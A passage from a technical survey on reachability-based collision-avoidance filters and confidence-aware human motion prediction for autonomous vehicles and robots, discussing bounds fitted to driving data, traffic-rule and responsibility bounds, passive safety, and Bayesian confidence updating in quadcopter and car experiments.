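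The solver needed linear constraints to finish within a hundredth of a second, so Leung and colleagues approximated $\mathcal{U}_{\text{safe}}$ linearly around the current control. The error stays small because the controls can't change much between steps. In theory, constraining only the next command is enough, but they constrained the next three to allow for the approximations.

In the lane-swapping trials, this rule was nearly as safe as switching and nearly as comfortable as no filter, although the worst case still included every action the human could take in a car with the same limits as the robot's. With no filter, the safety scores varied widely because they depended on what the human happened to do.

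Whether this answers the complaint about overcaution depends on how efficiency is measured. Leung and colleagues measured it by the forces on the car. They name the time taken to finish the manoeuvre as an alternative, and a robot that keeps giving way would do badly on that measure.

A simpler controller in the simulations assumed that the human would hold their current speed and heading, and updated this guess at every step. When the human car curved into the robot's lane, the guess lagged behind the curve and the cars collided. With the reachability constraint, the robot avoided a collision in the same test.

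Leung and colleagues trace the negative values of $V$ in their trials to details that the table left out, such as how fast the robot can steer. In the table, the robot's steering could jump to any angle, but turning the wheels from full left to full right takes about two seconds. In one run $V$ fell from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second, before the steering could catch up. Modelling both cars' steering rates would correct this and the human car's unrealistic agility, but the state would then need eight or nine numbers, which may be too many even for a computation done in advance. In later trials at about 4 m/s, the robot used its own laser scanners to track a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car. It swerved gently, and $V$ again dipped briefly below zero.

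A gentler controller doesn't shrink the unsafe set, so the planner keeps steering the robot into it. *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions* therefore gives the planner the value function too, by adding the lowest $V$ over all nearby cars to the planner's reward with a weight of 0.1. The paper tests this on a simulated highway with 100 other cars, where the reward encourages the robot to weave through dense traffic at high speed.

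| Planner's reward | Constraint near the boundary | Time with at least 3 s to collision | Mean speed | Time under intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without $V$ | None | 50.2% | 28.1 m/s | 0% |
| Without $V$ | $\mathcal{U}_{\text{safe}}$ for every close car | 99.9% | 21.0 m/s | 63.2% |
| With $V$ | None | 95.6% | 22.6 m/s | 0% |
| With $V$ | $\mathcal{U}_{\text{safe}}$ for every close car | 99.9% | 22.0 m/s | 18.1% |

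Interventions fell by more than two thirds and the car went slightly faster, even though the bound on human actions stayed the same. So a good part of the constant overriding came from a planner that couldn't anticipate the boundary. The evidence is limited, though, because each row covers only ten minutes of driving among simulated cars that followed standard traffic models and did not behave adversarially. Planning ahead also can't help once other cars have boxed the robot in.

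### Bounds fitted to recorded driving

The alternative is to shrink the bound on the human's actions. An early commercial system instead looked only a short time ahead. According to Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets*, Volvo's City Safety computed everywhere the car could be within half a second and checked for obstacles there, but only below 35 miles per hour. At higher speeds, the set of possible positions grew too large to be useful.

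Driggs-Campbell and colleagues replaced "everywhere the car could go" with "everywhere drivers usually go". From a collection of recorded trajectories, their method finds the set $\Delta$ of smallest area that still contains a chosen share $\alpha$ of them:

$$\min_{\Delta} \; \text{area}(\Delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{P}(\Delta) \ge \alpha$$

Here $\hat{P}(\Delta)$ is the fraction of recorded trajectories that lie wholly inside $\Delta$. A solver discards the trajectories whose removal makes the band around the rest as narrow as possible. The data came from ten people who made 1,000 lane changes in a driving simulator. Lane keeping and lane changing had separate sets, and a classifier trained on the drivers' use of turn signals selected between them.

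They then checked how many validation trajectories stayed inside the set and how much smaller the set was than a generic reachable set for a car at that speed.

| Share of recorded trajectories kept | Lane keeping: stayed inside | Lane keeping: area saved | Lane changing: stayed inside | Lane changing: area saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 64% | 84% | 11% |
| 90% | 72% | 72% | 68% | 43% |
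| 50% | 31% | 91% | 48% | 75% |

For lane keeping, this trade-off is worthwhile if the set is built from all the data. For lane changing, when a neighbouring robot most needs the forecast, one in six trajectories left the set even when it was built from every recorded example, and that set was only 11% smaller than the generic one. The nominal 90% sets contained only about 70% of the validation trajectories, so an engineer who read $\alpha$ as a probability of safety would have badly overestimated that probability.

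Driggs-Campbell and colleagues admit another drawback. Because the method minimises area, it first discards the trajectories with the most extreme steering, which are the ones a safety filter is meant to guard against.

*Data-driven reachability analysis for human-in-the-loop systems* (2017) comes closer to the bound on human actions used in this analysis. It adjusts the disturbance bounds to make the forward reachable set as small as possible within limits on accuracy and risk. In a lane-changing example, it reached over 85% accuracy with a risk below 25%. Such bounds would also shrink a backward unsafe set, but 85% accuracy leaves roughly one manoeuvre in seven uncovered.

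A fitted set also applies only to situations like the one it was fitted to. Shih (2019), in *Predicting Stochastic Human Forward Reachable Sets Based on Learned Human Behavior*, points out that a set learned from similar starting positions won't suit two vehicles that approach each other at a new angle. Shih instead used data from eight people to learn bounds that vary with time and with the joint position of the two vehicles. These bounds give nested sets that contain the future path with probabilities from 0.75 to 1. The outermost set has to contain every path, so anyone who needs certainty must still plan for the worst case.

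### Learning what a responsible driver would do

All of these are forward sets, and they describe what people do most of the time. Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, asked a narrower question: which controls do drivers allow themselves when a collision threatens? They assumed that reasonable drivers never put themselves where they could no longer avoid a crash. If $b(x)$ measures the separation between two cars, such a driver keeps

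$$\dot{b} \ge -\alpha(b)$$

which means that the separation may shrink quickly when it is large and only slowly when it is small. (This $\alpha$ is a function and has nothing to do with the share of trajectories above.) Steering and acceleration affect $b$ only through its second derivative, so they applied a limit of this kind twice. That gives an inequality, linear in both drivers' controls, which changes with the state. They fitted $\alpha$ to recordings of highway lane swaps and solved the backward game with the inequality as an extra rule.

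The extra rule makes it matter who moves first. Leung, Veer and colleagues reversed the order of the standard game, so the human first picks any control that leaves the robot some way to satisfy the rule, and the robot then has to satisfy it. If the human chose second, only the human would be responsible for satisfying the rule, and the robot could drive recklessly and count on everyone else to dodge.

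They describe the ordinary worst case as impractical, because at some speeds a car would count as unsafe merely for travelling alongside in the next lane. This is in some tension with the earlier defence of backward sets, which has the same first author. Their own numbers partly support that defence. With a two-second horizon, the unsafe share of the state grid fell only from 10.9% to 9.8%. The unsafe set did become noticeably narrower, and its width is what matters for cars in adjacent lanes. But on logs of real traffic, the mean value rose only from 4.30 to 4.42, and the 5th percentile was positive under both analyses, so more than 95% of the logged situations were already safe against the full worst case. Two seconds is a short horizon, and a longer one could only lower these values.

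The rule is fitted only to drivers who avoided collisions. A driver who drifts across the line while looking at a phone breaks the rule, and the guarantee then no longer holds. The engineer can't determine from the recordings how often that happens.

### Bounds taken from a forecast

A bound can also depend on what the human seems to be doing at the moment. Li, Sun and colleagues (2020) reasoned in *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* that a car turning left is unlikely to turn right suddenly. They took about 4,300 pairs of acceleration and turning rate from trajectories forecast at a T-junction and a roundabout, and sorted them into six driving modes: slowing down, holding steady, speeding up, turning left, turning right and going round a roundabout. The smallest rectangle around each cluster became the human action bound for that mode.

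The solver computes a value function for each mode, plus one for the full worst case. It does this in advance because a five-dimensional value function takes hours to compute. On the road, the robot forecasts the human car's path, works out which mode the forecast belongs to, and uses that mode's value function. It falls back on the full worst case only if the forecast actions lie outside all six rectangles. Unlike the confidence-based methods, this method doesn't test whether the human has been following the forecasts.

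Li and colleagues put the probability of safety at

$$p_{\text{safety}} = p_{\text{predict}} \times p_{\text{mode}}$$

where $p_{\text{predict}}$ is the probability of the forecast and $p_{\text{mode}}$ that of the mode given the forecast. With values of 0.9 and 0.8, the robot would be safe with probability 0.72. That is a very weak promise for a car.

Their simulations had six cases, each with 10 or 20 starting positions and a robot that aimed to drive at 2 m/s. There were 32 approaches to within half a metre without a filter, one with the full worst case, and two with the forecast-based bounds. The robot strayed less from its path with the forecast-based bounds than with the full worst case in five of the six cases. Its mean deviation over all six was about 2.3 with the forecast-based bounds, 13% less than the 2.6 with the full worst case.

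In the remaining case it did much worse, with a maximum deviation of 16.7 against 4.0. The robot moved to the kerb to avoid the other car, and the kerb filter then took over and kept the robot going the wrong way, so it never got back to its path. A smaller bound can't prevent this kind of conflict between two filters. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of a better high-level planner.

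The larger weakness is that the simulated human car drove exactly as forecast. The tests therefore measured how much smoother driving becomes when the robot knows the human's mode, but not what happens when the robot has the mode wrong. In the braking example from the previous section, a robot 15 m beyond the collision radius is safe against someone who accelerates at no more than 4 m/s², which requires 12.5 m, but unsafe against someone who accelerates at 6 m/s², which requires 25 m. If the human switches from the first mode to the second at that point, the robot is well inside the new unsafe set even if it loads the correct table at once.

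### Bounds taken from traffic rules

Traffic law is an appealing source of bounds because it doesn't depend on who happened to be in the data. In *set-based prediction*, which Matthias Althoff and John Dolan applied to road vehicles in 2011, the robot first computes all the space another car could occupy and then removes whatever that car could reach only by breaking a rule. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) gives the example of a road with a no-passing sign. A car can reach a legal position there illegally, by overtaking and pulling back in, so removing only the illegal positions isn't enough. In the paper's method, the rules are logical formulas about whole trajectories, so a position counts as reachable only if the car can get there legally.

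*SanDRA* (2025) still uses this approach. It lets a large language model propose driving decisions and checks them with reachable sets. It checks for collisions against everything the other cars could legally do, but checks following distance against only their most likely path. The resulting guarantee holds as long as the other cars behave consistently with the assumed rules and models, so it doesn't cover a driver who runs a red light.

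Rule-breaking can also leave a planner with no valid plan. *Real-Time Capable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving Using Reachable Sets* (2023) gives the example of a car that cuts in illegally, so that for a while the robot can't keep a safe distance. The method therefore heavily penalizes falling short of that distance instead of forbidding it, so the planner still returns a plan and the robot restores the gap as best it can.

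*Responsibility-sensitive safety*, or RSS, starts from blame. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua proposed it in 2017, with the aim that a self-driving car should never cause an accident, although others may still crash into it. Its best-known rule sets a following distance. Suppose the car in front, at speed $v_f$, brakes at the maximum rate $b$. The car behind, at speed $v_r$, accelerates at $a$ for a response time $\rho$ before it too brakes at $b$. To avoid contact it needs a gap of

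$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2 - v_f^2}{2b}$$

With both cars at 20 m/s, half a second to respond, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking at 8 m/s², the required gap is 12.8 m. The rule allows for hard braking by the car in front. It saves space by relying on the driver behind to keep their own distance and on others not to cut in. *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) writes RSS, leaving response time aside, as a reachability problem in which each car has only one available control, a fixed deceleration. There is therefore nothing to maximise or minimise, as there would be in a game.

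The bound can fail without anyone behaving badly. If the car in front hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, it decelerates far harder than 8 m/s². If the follower is 12.8 m behind and uses its full response time, as the rule allows, it will hit the car at 20 m/s.

The simulated highway study also tested RSS as a constraint, and it overrode the planner more often than full worst-case reachability did. With $V$ in the planner's reward, the RSS constraint intervened 57.5% of the time at a mean speed of 20.3 m/s, compared with 18.1% and 22.0 m/s for reachability. Safety was about the same. When the planner ignored $V$, the intervention rates were much closer, at 67.2% for RSS and 63.2% for reachability. Reachability's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the planner and filter sharing one definition of danger, as the study also suggests. The comparison also doesn't fully separate rules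 from worst cases, because the reachability filter used the RSS distances to define its failure set.

The limits on each car's controls can also reflect its share of responsibility for avoiding a crash. Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues consider a car that merges in front of a faster one. They reduce the faster car's steering and acceleration limits because it is already in the lane and shouldn't bear equal responsibility. The merging car keeps its full range of controls but gets a lower top speed. In a second example, the steering limits of both cars shrink with speed, down to a fifth of their full size at top speed. The unsafe sets change shape considerably in both examples. Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues chose these limits by hand, as an illustration, and a driver who speeds up to close the gap on a merging car would break the limits in the first example.

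### Asking only that the robot be at rest

All of the bounds above narrow the actions assumed possible for people. *Passive safety* keeps the full worst case for people and weakens the requirement on the robot, so that contact is allowed as long as the robot is standing still. The human action bound stays the same, and the failure set shrinks to states in which the robot is moving while in contact with a person.

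The corridor example shows what this buys. A robot at speed $v$ that brakes at $a$ needs $v/a$ seconds to stop. In that time it covers $v^2/2a$ and a person approaching at $w$ covers $wv/a$, so the gap must exceed

$$r + \frac{v^2}{2a} + \frac{wv}{a}$$

Requiring no contact at all adds a further $w^2/2a$ to the gap, which is the distance the person would gain on the robot while it accelerates in reverse to the person's speed. For a robot that moves at 1 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², with a collision radius of 0.5 m, dropping this requirement reduces the gap from 2.75 m to 1.75 m against a person who moves at 2 m/s. Against a runner at 5 m/s, it reduces the gap from 9.5 m to 3.25 m, though the 9.5 m figure assumes that the robot can reverse as fast as the person runs.

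The gap beyond $r$ shrinks to zero as the robot slows to a stop. A stationary robot is therefore always safe by this definition, even in a closed room or in the middle of a crowd, and the safe set is never empty. Several people no longer create conflicting demands, because braking satisfies them all. The robot can also keep moving slowly where the stricter requirement would have ruled out even standing still. With a person 1 m away who can move at 2 m/s, it may move forward at 0.45 m/s.

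In exchange, the person loses protection from collisions they walk into, which may be acceptable for a small indoor robot but much less so for one that stops across a cycle path. Roboticists also use a stricter version, *passive friendly safety*, in which the robot must stop early enough for the other party to stop too. If the person decelerates at $b$, this adds $w^2/2b$ to the gap. If they can't brake harder than the robot, this cancels the whole saving.

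*Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions* warns that stopping abruptly on a highway can also be dangerous, because it can cause rear-end collisions. A related family of methods, which Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues call contingency safety, requires that the robot can always come to a stop without colliding on the way. These methods usually ensure this by assuming that the other cars will carry on as expected, so they again depend on a guess about what people will do.

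## How does a robot judge its model of a person and adjust its forecast?

Li and colleagues' filter had no check on its forecasts, but such a check takes little computation. At every step, the robot observes the person's action and can calculate that action's probability under its model. A run of improbable actions suggests that the model is missing something, and the robot can widen its forecast in response.

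A group at Berkeley developed the version that most later work builds on. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) used it to fly a small quadcopter around a walking person. *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) added an analysis of how the forecasts relate to reachable sets. Bajcsy's doctoral dissertation, *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), combines the two papers in one chapter.

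### A person who usually takes the best step

The model starts from a *utility* $Q(x,u)$, a score for taking action $u$ in state $x$. The walking person has a goal $g$, walks at speed $v$ and chooses a heading $u$ for each time step $\Delta t$. The score is minus the length of the whole trip if it begins with that step:

$$Q(x,u;g) = -v\,\Delta t - \big\| x + v\,\Delta t\,(\cos u, \sin u) - g \big\|$$

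The first term is the length of the step and the second is the distance still to go, so a step straight towards the goal scores best.

People don't always take the best step, so the model assigns a probability to every action:

$$P(u \mid x;\beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u')}}$$

This is the *noisily rational* or *Boltzmann* model, which robotics borrowed from econometrics and mathematical psychology. Better actions are exponentially more likely, and $\beta$ sets how much more. At $\beta = 0$, every action is equally likely, whatever its utility. As $\beta$ grows, nearly all the probability moves to the best action.

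Researchers have traditionally called $\beta$ the rationality coefficient, so a low value means an irrational person. Fisac and colleagues keep the formula but call $\beta$ *model confidence*, because a low value may instead mean that the robot's model is missing something. For example, someone who steps around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but looks irrational to a robot whose map doesn't include the spill. Under this reading, the robot has to keep estimating $\beta$, because how well its model fits can change from one second to the next, whereas a person's rationality might be a fixed trait that an engineer could measure once.

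The size of $\beta$ is meaningful only relative to the scale of $Q$, which it multiplies. Measuring distances in centimetres instead of metres would make every utility a hundred times larger and the matching $\beta$ a hundred times smaller, so values of $\beta$ from different papers can't be compared on their own.

### Updating the confidence

Suppose a person can only step towards the goal, sideways or away from it, with utilities of 0, −1 and −2 respectively. The walking model gives these values, apart from a constant that cancels out of the formula, for steps of length 1 when the goal is far away. Let $\beta$ be either 0.1 (low confidence) or 3 (high confidence).

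For $\beta = 3$ the three exponentials are 1, 0.0498 and 0.0025, which add up to 1.0523. For $\beta = 0.1$ they are 1, 0.9048 and 0.8187, which add up to 2.7236. Dividing each exponential by the total for its $\beta$ gives the probabilities.

| Action | Utility | Probability if β = 0.1 | Probability if β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | 0 | 0.367 | 0.950 |
| Sideways | −1 | 0.332 | 0.047 |
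| Away | −2 | 0.301 | 0.002 |

The robot's belief $b(\beta)$ is its probability for each value of $\beta$. After it sees an action $u$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta) = \frac{P(u \mid x;\beta)\, b(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'} P(u \mid x;\beta')\, b(\beta')}$$

Start from even odds and let the person step sideways. The probability of low confidence becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.332}{0.5 \times 0.332 + 0.5 \times 0.047} \approx 0.875$$

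Later steps are easier to follow as odds. A sideways step multiplies the odds of low confidence by 0.332/0.047, which is 7.0 when calculated from the unrounded probabilities. A goalward step divides them by 0.950/0.367, or 2.6. Two goalward steps divide them by 6.7, which nearly cancels the sideways step and leaves the probability of low confidence at 0.51. A step away from the goal is much stronger evidence, multiplying the odds by about 128, and the robot needs to see about five goalward steps before the odds return to even.

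To forecast the next action, the robot averages the two columns of the table, weighted by its belief. The next table starts from even odds and shows what happens as the person keeps walking towards the goal.

| Goalward steps seen | Probability that β = 0.1 | Forecast: sideways | Forecast: away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.190 | 0.151 |
| 1 | 0.279 | 0.127 | 0.085 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.084 | 0.041 |
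| 5 | 0.009 | 0.0497 | 0.005 |

If the robot ignores every action with a forecast probability below 0.05, it drops "away" after two goalward steps, because the forecast for "away" is then $0.130 \times 0.301 + 0.870 \times 0.002$, or about 0.041. Its worst-case guarantee no longer covers a person who turns back. After five goalward steps it also drops "sideways", and is prepared only for someone who walks straight to the goal. If the first step had been sideways instead, the forecast for "away" would have risen to 0.263.

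### Letting old evidence fade

Bayes' rule on its own assumes that $\beta$ never changes. Evidence then piles up without limit, and a person who has behaved predictably for a long time can do several surprising things before the belief moves much. Bajcsy describes a small reset that prevents this. Between observations, the robot assumes that with probability $\varepsilon$ someone has drawn $\beta$ afresh from the starting belief $b_0$:

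$$b(\beta) \;\leftarrow\; (1-\varepsilon)\, b(\beta) + \varepsilon\, b_0(\beta)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ in the three-action example, the effect is large. After ten sideways steps, the robot without a reset needs to see 21 goalward steps before high confidence is the more likely value again. With the reset it needs four. The reset speeds up distrust as well. After ten goalward steps, low confidence takes the lead after two sideways steps instead of five. (Bajcsy writes at one point that a small $\varepsilon$ makes the belief adapt faster, but by this formula a large one does.)

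The reset also limits how sure the robot can become. The probability of low confidence never falls below about 0.016, however long the person walks towards the goal. This keeps the forecast for "sideways" at 0.052, just above the cut-off, so the robot still prepares for it.

The real system has many headings and more values of $\beta$, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Fisac and colleagues used about ten values of $\beta$, and the dissertation uses five. The number is small because the robot has to update all of them at every step.

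Often the robot doesn't know the person's goal either. If there are only a few possible goals, it can hold a joint belief over pairs of goal and $\beta$. When the person turns from one known goal to another, the belief shifts toward the new goal. If they head for a place that isn't on the list, their motion fits none of the goals well, so the probability moves to low values of $\beta$ for every goal. For quantities with too many possible values, the robot can keep a single running estimate and apply the confidence update to that, as the quadcopter does for walking speed. The robot can also use a fall in confidence to decide when a computationally demanding re-estimate is worth making.

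### From a forecast to a flight path

The quadcopter shared a room 3.66 m square with the person. It planned to fly at up to 0.25 m/s in each direction, while the person walked at about 1 m/s. The quadcopter failed if it entered a square with 0.3 m sides centred on the person, at any height. With half a side as the collision radius, the open-floor formula from earlier gives an unsafe radius of about 2.4 m over three seconds, even if the person only walks. When the person is in the middle of the room, only the corners are outside that radius.

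Fisac and colleagues therefore kept the worst case for the robot's own errors and used probabilities for the person. The planner treats the quadcopter as a point that can change velocity instantly, which no real quadcopter can do, and wind may also push it off course. An earlier method called FaSTrack accounts for these errors by using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to solve a game in which the tracking controller minimizes the quadcopter's distance from the planned position, while the path and the wind maximize it. The solution gives a *tracking-error bound*, a box around the planned position that the real quadcopter is guaranteed never to leave, and the controller that keeps it there. FaSTrack computes both once, in advance.

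In flight, the robot forecasts the probability that the person will be at each position on a grid, one future step at a time. It does this for each value of $\beta$ and averages the results, weighted by its belief in each value. For every point on a candidate path, it adds up the forecast probabilities of all the positions where the person could touch the box. If the box measures $E_x$ by $E_y$ seen from above, those positions form a rectangle of $0.3 + E_x$ by $0.3 + E_y$ metres. The planner rejects the point if the total exceeds a threshold, which Fisac and colleagues set at 1%.

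The 1% applies to each moment separately, not to the flight as a whole. The exact collision probability for a whole path depends on how the person's positions at different times go together, which takes too long to compute in flight. Treating the moments as independent would be far too pessimistic, since a person who isn't in the way now is unlikely to be in the way a tenth of a second later. With short enough time steps, the estimate would approach certainty for almost any path. Fisac and colleagues took the largest probability at any single moment instead:

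$$P_{\text{collision}} \approx \max_{\tau} \; P(\text{person within reach of the box at time } \tau)$$

Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this errs on the optimistic side. A path with ten moments at 0.9% each passes the test, but its total risk could be anywhere from 0.9% to 9%. Assuming worst-case tracking pushes the estimate the other way, so the result is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true risk. They argue that constant replanning makes up for the optimism, because the robot can change course as the estimate rises. They also write in their introduction that the method guarantees collision-free flight with arbitrarily high probability. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues are more careful in their 2020 abstract, where they write that the paths have this property "to a good approximation".

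Low confidence is supposed to make the robot more cautious by moving the forecast closer to the person's forward reachable set, a disc that grows at walking speed. The forecast matches this set for any finite $\beta$ if the threshold is zero, but a positive threshold excludes part of the disc. Bajcsy points out that the share of the disc above the threshold shrinks towards zero as the robot looks further ahead.

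This happens because a very uncertain forecast spreads its probability over a large area, leaving little in any one place. Suppose the robot spread the probability evenly over the whole disc. After one second the disc covers 3.1 m², and the 0.09 m² square has a 2.9% chance of containing the person wherever it is in the disc, so the planner rejects every position there. After two seconds the disc covers 12.6 m² and the chance falls to 0.7%, so the planner accepts every position, including those right in front of the person. A larger tracking-error box only delays the switch from rejecting to accepting. A real low-confidence forecast is less even than this, because random steps partly cancel and leave more probability near the middle. In the dissertation, Bajcsy suggests choosing the threshold to suit how often the robot replans, and concedes that a guarantee for one plan wouldn't ensure that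 a safe plan exists the next time the robot looks for one.

### The quadcopter tests

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people with a motion-capture system, then replayed each recording while a simulated quadcopter flew to its own goal. They tested three versions of the quadcopter on the same walks. One estimated $\beta$ during the flight, one kept it at 0.05 and one kept it at 10.

In the first setting, people walked straight to a goal the robot knew about. All three versions did about equally well on safety, measured by the smallest distance to the person, and on travel time. Fisac and colleagues had expected the low-confidence robot to be slower.

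In the second setting, a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about was in the way. The robot that estimated $\beta$ almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than the other two, which both came closer to the person. In the third setting, people walked to two goals the robot knew about and then back to the start, which wasn't on its list of goals. The smallest distance to the person was similar for all three robots, and the one that estimated $\beta$ was several seconds faster.

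Surprisingly, the low-confidence robot came closer to people around the spill, though permanent distrust ought to be the safe choice. The thin forecasts described above may partly explain this, but Fisac and colleagues don't test that explanation.

The results support estimating $\beta$ rather than fixing it at an extreme. Fisac and colleagues didn't compare the method with a sensible fixed value in between, such as 1, or with the full worst case, so the results don't show that it beats either. The person's motion was recorded, so the person couldn't react to the quadcopter. The model also ignores such reactions, which the paper justifies by making the robot solely responsible for avoiding the person.

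The group also flew a Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized quadcopter, around a real pedestrian. When its confidence in its model of the person was fixed at a low level, it swerved suddenly and much too far as the person turned to avoid the spill. When confidence was fixed at a high level, it kept forecasting a straight walk and came dangerously close. When it estimated its confidence instead, it made only a minor correction. The later work adds simulated cars, including one that swerves around a pothole and one that turns onto an unmapped road. In both cases the forecast widened when the driver departed from the model, and in the pothole case it narrowed again after the swerve.

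### More people and faster forecasts

A joint forecast for several people, like the joint game, becomes too large to compute as the number of people grows. Bajcsy (2019), in the workshop talk *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, uses the example of 1,000 positions for each agent. At that size, four agents have a trillion joint positions.

SCAFFOLD, which Bajcsy, Sylvia Herbert and colleagues published in 2019, forecasts each person separately instead of jointly and relies on the confidence estimate to account for any interaction between them. The robots plan in a fixed order of priority, so each one only has to avoid the people and the higher-priority robots. Bajcsy's dissertation describes a trial with two quadcopters and two people whose paths crossed. When the people stepped around each other, neither was walking straight to a goal any more, so both forecasts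 widened and one quadcopter waited. Once the people had passed, the forecasts narrowed and both quadcopters finished their flights. In a simulation, five robots reached their goals safely among ten people who steered around one another in ways the model didn't include.

In a crowd, people step around each other all the time. The robot can't tell this ordinary politeness from a real failure of its model, and it becomes more cautious in both cases.

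Forecasts also took so long to compute that robots in the earlier demonstrations had to move slowly, as Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) observe in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*. If a person walking at 1.42 m/s and a robot moving at 1 m/s head towards each other, they get 24 cm closer during a forecast that takes a tenth of a second.

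Their version replaces the sum over every position with 8,192 simulated walkers, or particles. Each walker gets a goal and a value of $\beta$ drawn from the current belief, then takes random steps according to the Boltzmann formula. The forecast is the share of walkers in each grid cell, after some smoothing. The walkers don't affect one another, so a graphics processor (GPU) can move them all at once.

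| Set-up | Time for a ten-step forecast of one person |
|---|---|
| CPU, ordinary Python | 2.493 s |
| CPU, compiled | 0.229 s |
| GPU, not compiled | 3.253 s |
| GPU, compiled | 0.008 s |

Lu and colleagues report 125 forecasts a second (last row), a 300-fold speed-up over the first row. The gain over compiled code on the same CPU is about 29-fold, so roughly a tenfold improvement came from compiling and the rest from the GPU. All four rows use the new particle method, which they say is already much faster than the full calculation.

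They tested it on a wheeled robot in a 9.6 by 5.4 m room with up to five people. With five people and 21 possible goals, forecasting slowed to 11 times a second, still slightly faster than the robot replanned, and the robot averaged 0.7 m/s. With two people and a different controller, the robot made 45 forecasts a second and reached 1.1 m/s.

Even with faster computing, the forecasts covered most of the free floor when several people were nearby, and the robot became too conservative. Lu and colleagues solved this by ruling out fast movement for anyone the camera saw standing still. They set this restricted bound by hand, and it fails when someone standing still starts to move.

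The robot also had some near misses. Lu and colleagues attribute these to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and real behaviour, and note that people often changed course because of the robot. Their system was more permissive than the quadcopter's in several ways. It had no tracking-error bound, and its collision threshold was 10% instead of 1%. When the planner found no collision-free path in time, the robot kept following the old one. The system combined the forecasts for different people by taking the highest single probability in each cell. If five people each have a 9% chance of being in a cell, the cell stays below the threshold, even though there is a 38% chance that at least one of them is there if they move independently.

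### Confidence in a neural network's forecast

The Boltzmann model needs a utility and a short list of goals, which suits a person crossing a room better than a driver at a junction. Neural networks trained on recorded traffic can take account of lanes, stop lines and the movements of nearby cars, but they have no $\beta$ to adjust. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, show how to add one. Their network, Trajectron++, forecasts the human driver's turning rate and acceleration as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. They stretch it according to confidence:

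$$u \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\mu,\; \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma\right), \qquad 0.03 \le \beta \le 1$$

At $\beta = 1$ the robot uses the forecast unchanged. At $\beta = 0.03$ the forecast's standard deviations are 5.8 times as large. The robot updates its belief over these two values of $\beta$ by Bayes' rule, with the same reset as before, and uses their average weighted by that belief.

A stretched forecast widens the limits on the driver's actions. This enlarges the forward reachable tube, which combines the human car's forward reachable sets over the next three seconds. Recomputing the tube at every step would take too long, and preparing a few tubes in advance would be too coarse because the limits can take any value.

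Nakamura and Bansal instead compute a *parameter-conditioned* tube. They treat the car's starting speed and its limits on turning rate and acceleration as extra state variables that never change, and solve the reachability problem once for all their values. The robot then gets the tube it needs by plugging the current limits into the solution. The enlarged problem has 14 dimensions, so they solve it with DeepReach instead of a grid. Checking for a collision then takes 0.0037 seconds on average. Like DeepReach's other solutions, the learned tube is unverified, and it applies only to limits within the range used in training.

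They tested the method on two recorded scenes from the nuScenes driving dataset, chosen because they show manoeuvres that are rare in the data and that the network was likely to forecast badly. In both scenes, the robot car approaches a junction at 21 m/s and can only brake.

In the first, a human driver starts from rest in the rightmost lane and makes a U-turn. Trajectron++ forecasts that the car will stay put or move slowly. The robot's confidence in this forecast falls as soon as the car turns, and it detects a possible collision 52 m before the stop line. It stops in time by braking at 4.2 m/s². With the unmodified forecast, it detects the danger only 10 m before the line. Even braking at its maximum of 10 m/s², it needs 22 m to stop, so it ends up in the middle of the junction and hits the other car.

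In the second scene, a human driver runs a stop sign while the surrounding cars stay stopped. The network bases its forecast partly on the neighbouring cars, so it predicts that this car will wait too. With the confidence estimate, the robot detects the danger 47.8 m before the line and brakes to a stop at 4.6 m/s². (A figure caption gives 37.3 m, but the stated braking fits the longer distance.) Without the estimate, the robot has only 5.8 m left and crashes. In both scenes, the confidence estimate gives the robot about two more seconds to respond.

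That is a useful gain, but Nakamura and Bansal tuned the lower limit of 0.03 by hand until the car was safe in these same two scenes without being overly cautious. They don't report how often the method would brake unnecessarily in the rest of the dataset.

The other setting, $\gamma$, determines how much of the forecast the robot guards against. For each control, the bound is an interval around the mean that holds a share $\gamma$ of the probability. Nakamura and Bansal set $\gamma = 0.075$, so each interval holds only 7.5% of the forecast. Their formula sets the probability inside the interval, not outside it, equal to $\gamma$. This fits their warning that high values can make the car too cautious, which would be false if $\gamma$ were the share left outside. They chose 0.075 so that the tubes would look like ones that Trajectron++'s developers had obtained by random sampling.

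In a normal distribution, the middle 7.5% extends 0.094 standard deviations either side of the mean. If errors in the two controls are independent, both fall inside their intervals about 0.6% of the time. At the lowest confidence, the interval widens to 0.54 of the original forecast's standard deviations either side of the mean, which would still hold only 41% of a driver's actions if that forecast were accurate. The tube is still far from a worst case, but it covers more of the likely positions than you would expect from these figures, because it includes a driver who stays at the edge of the interval for the full three seconds, whereas real errors partly cancel.

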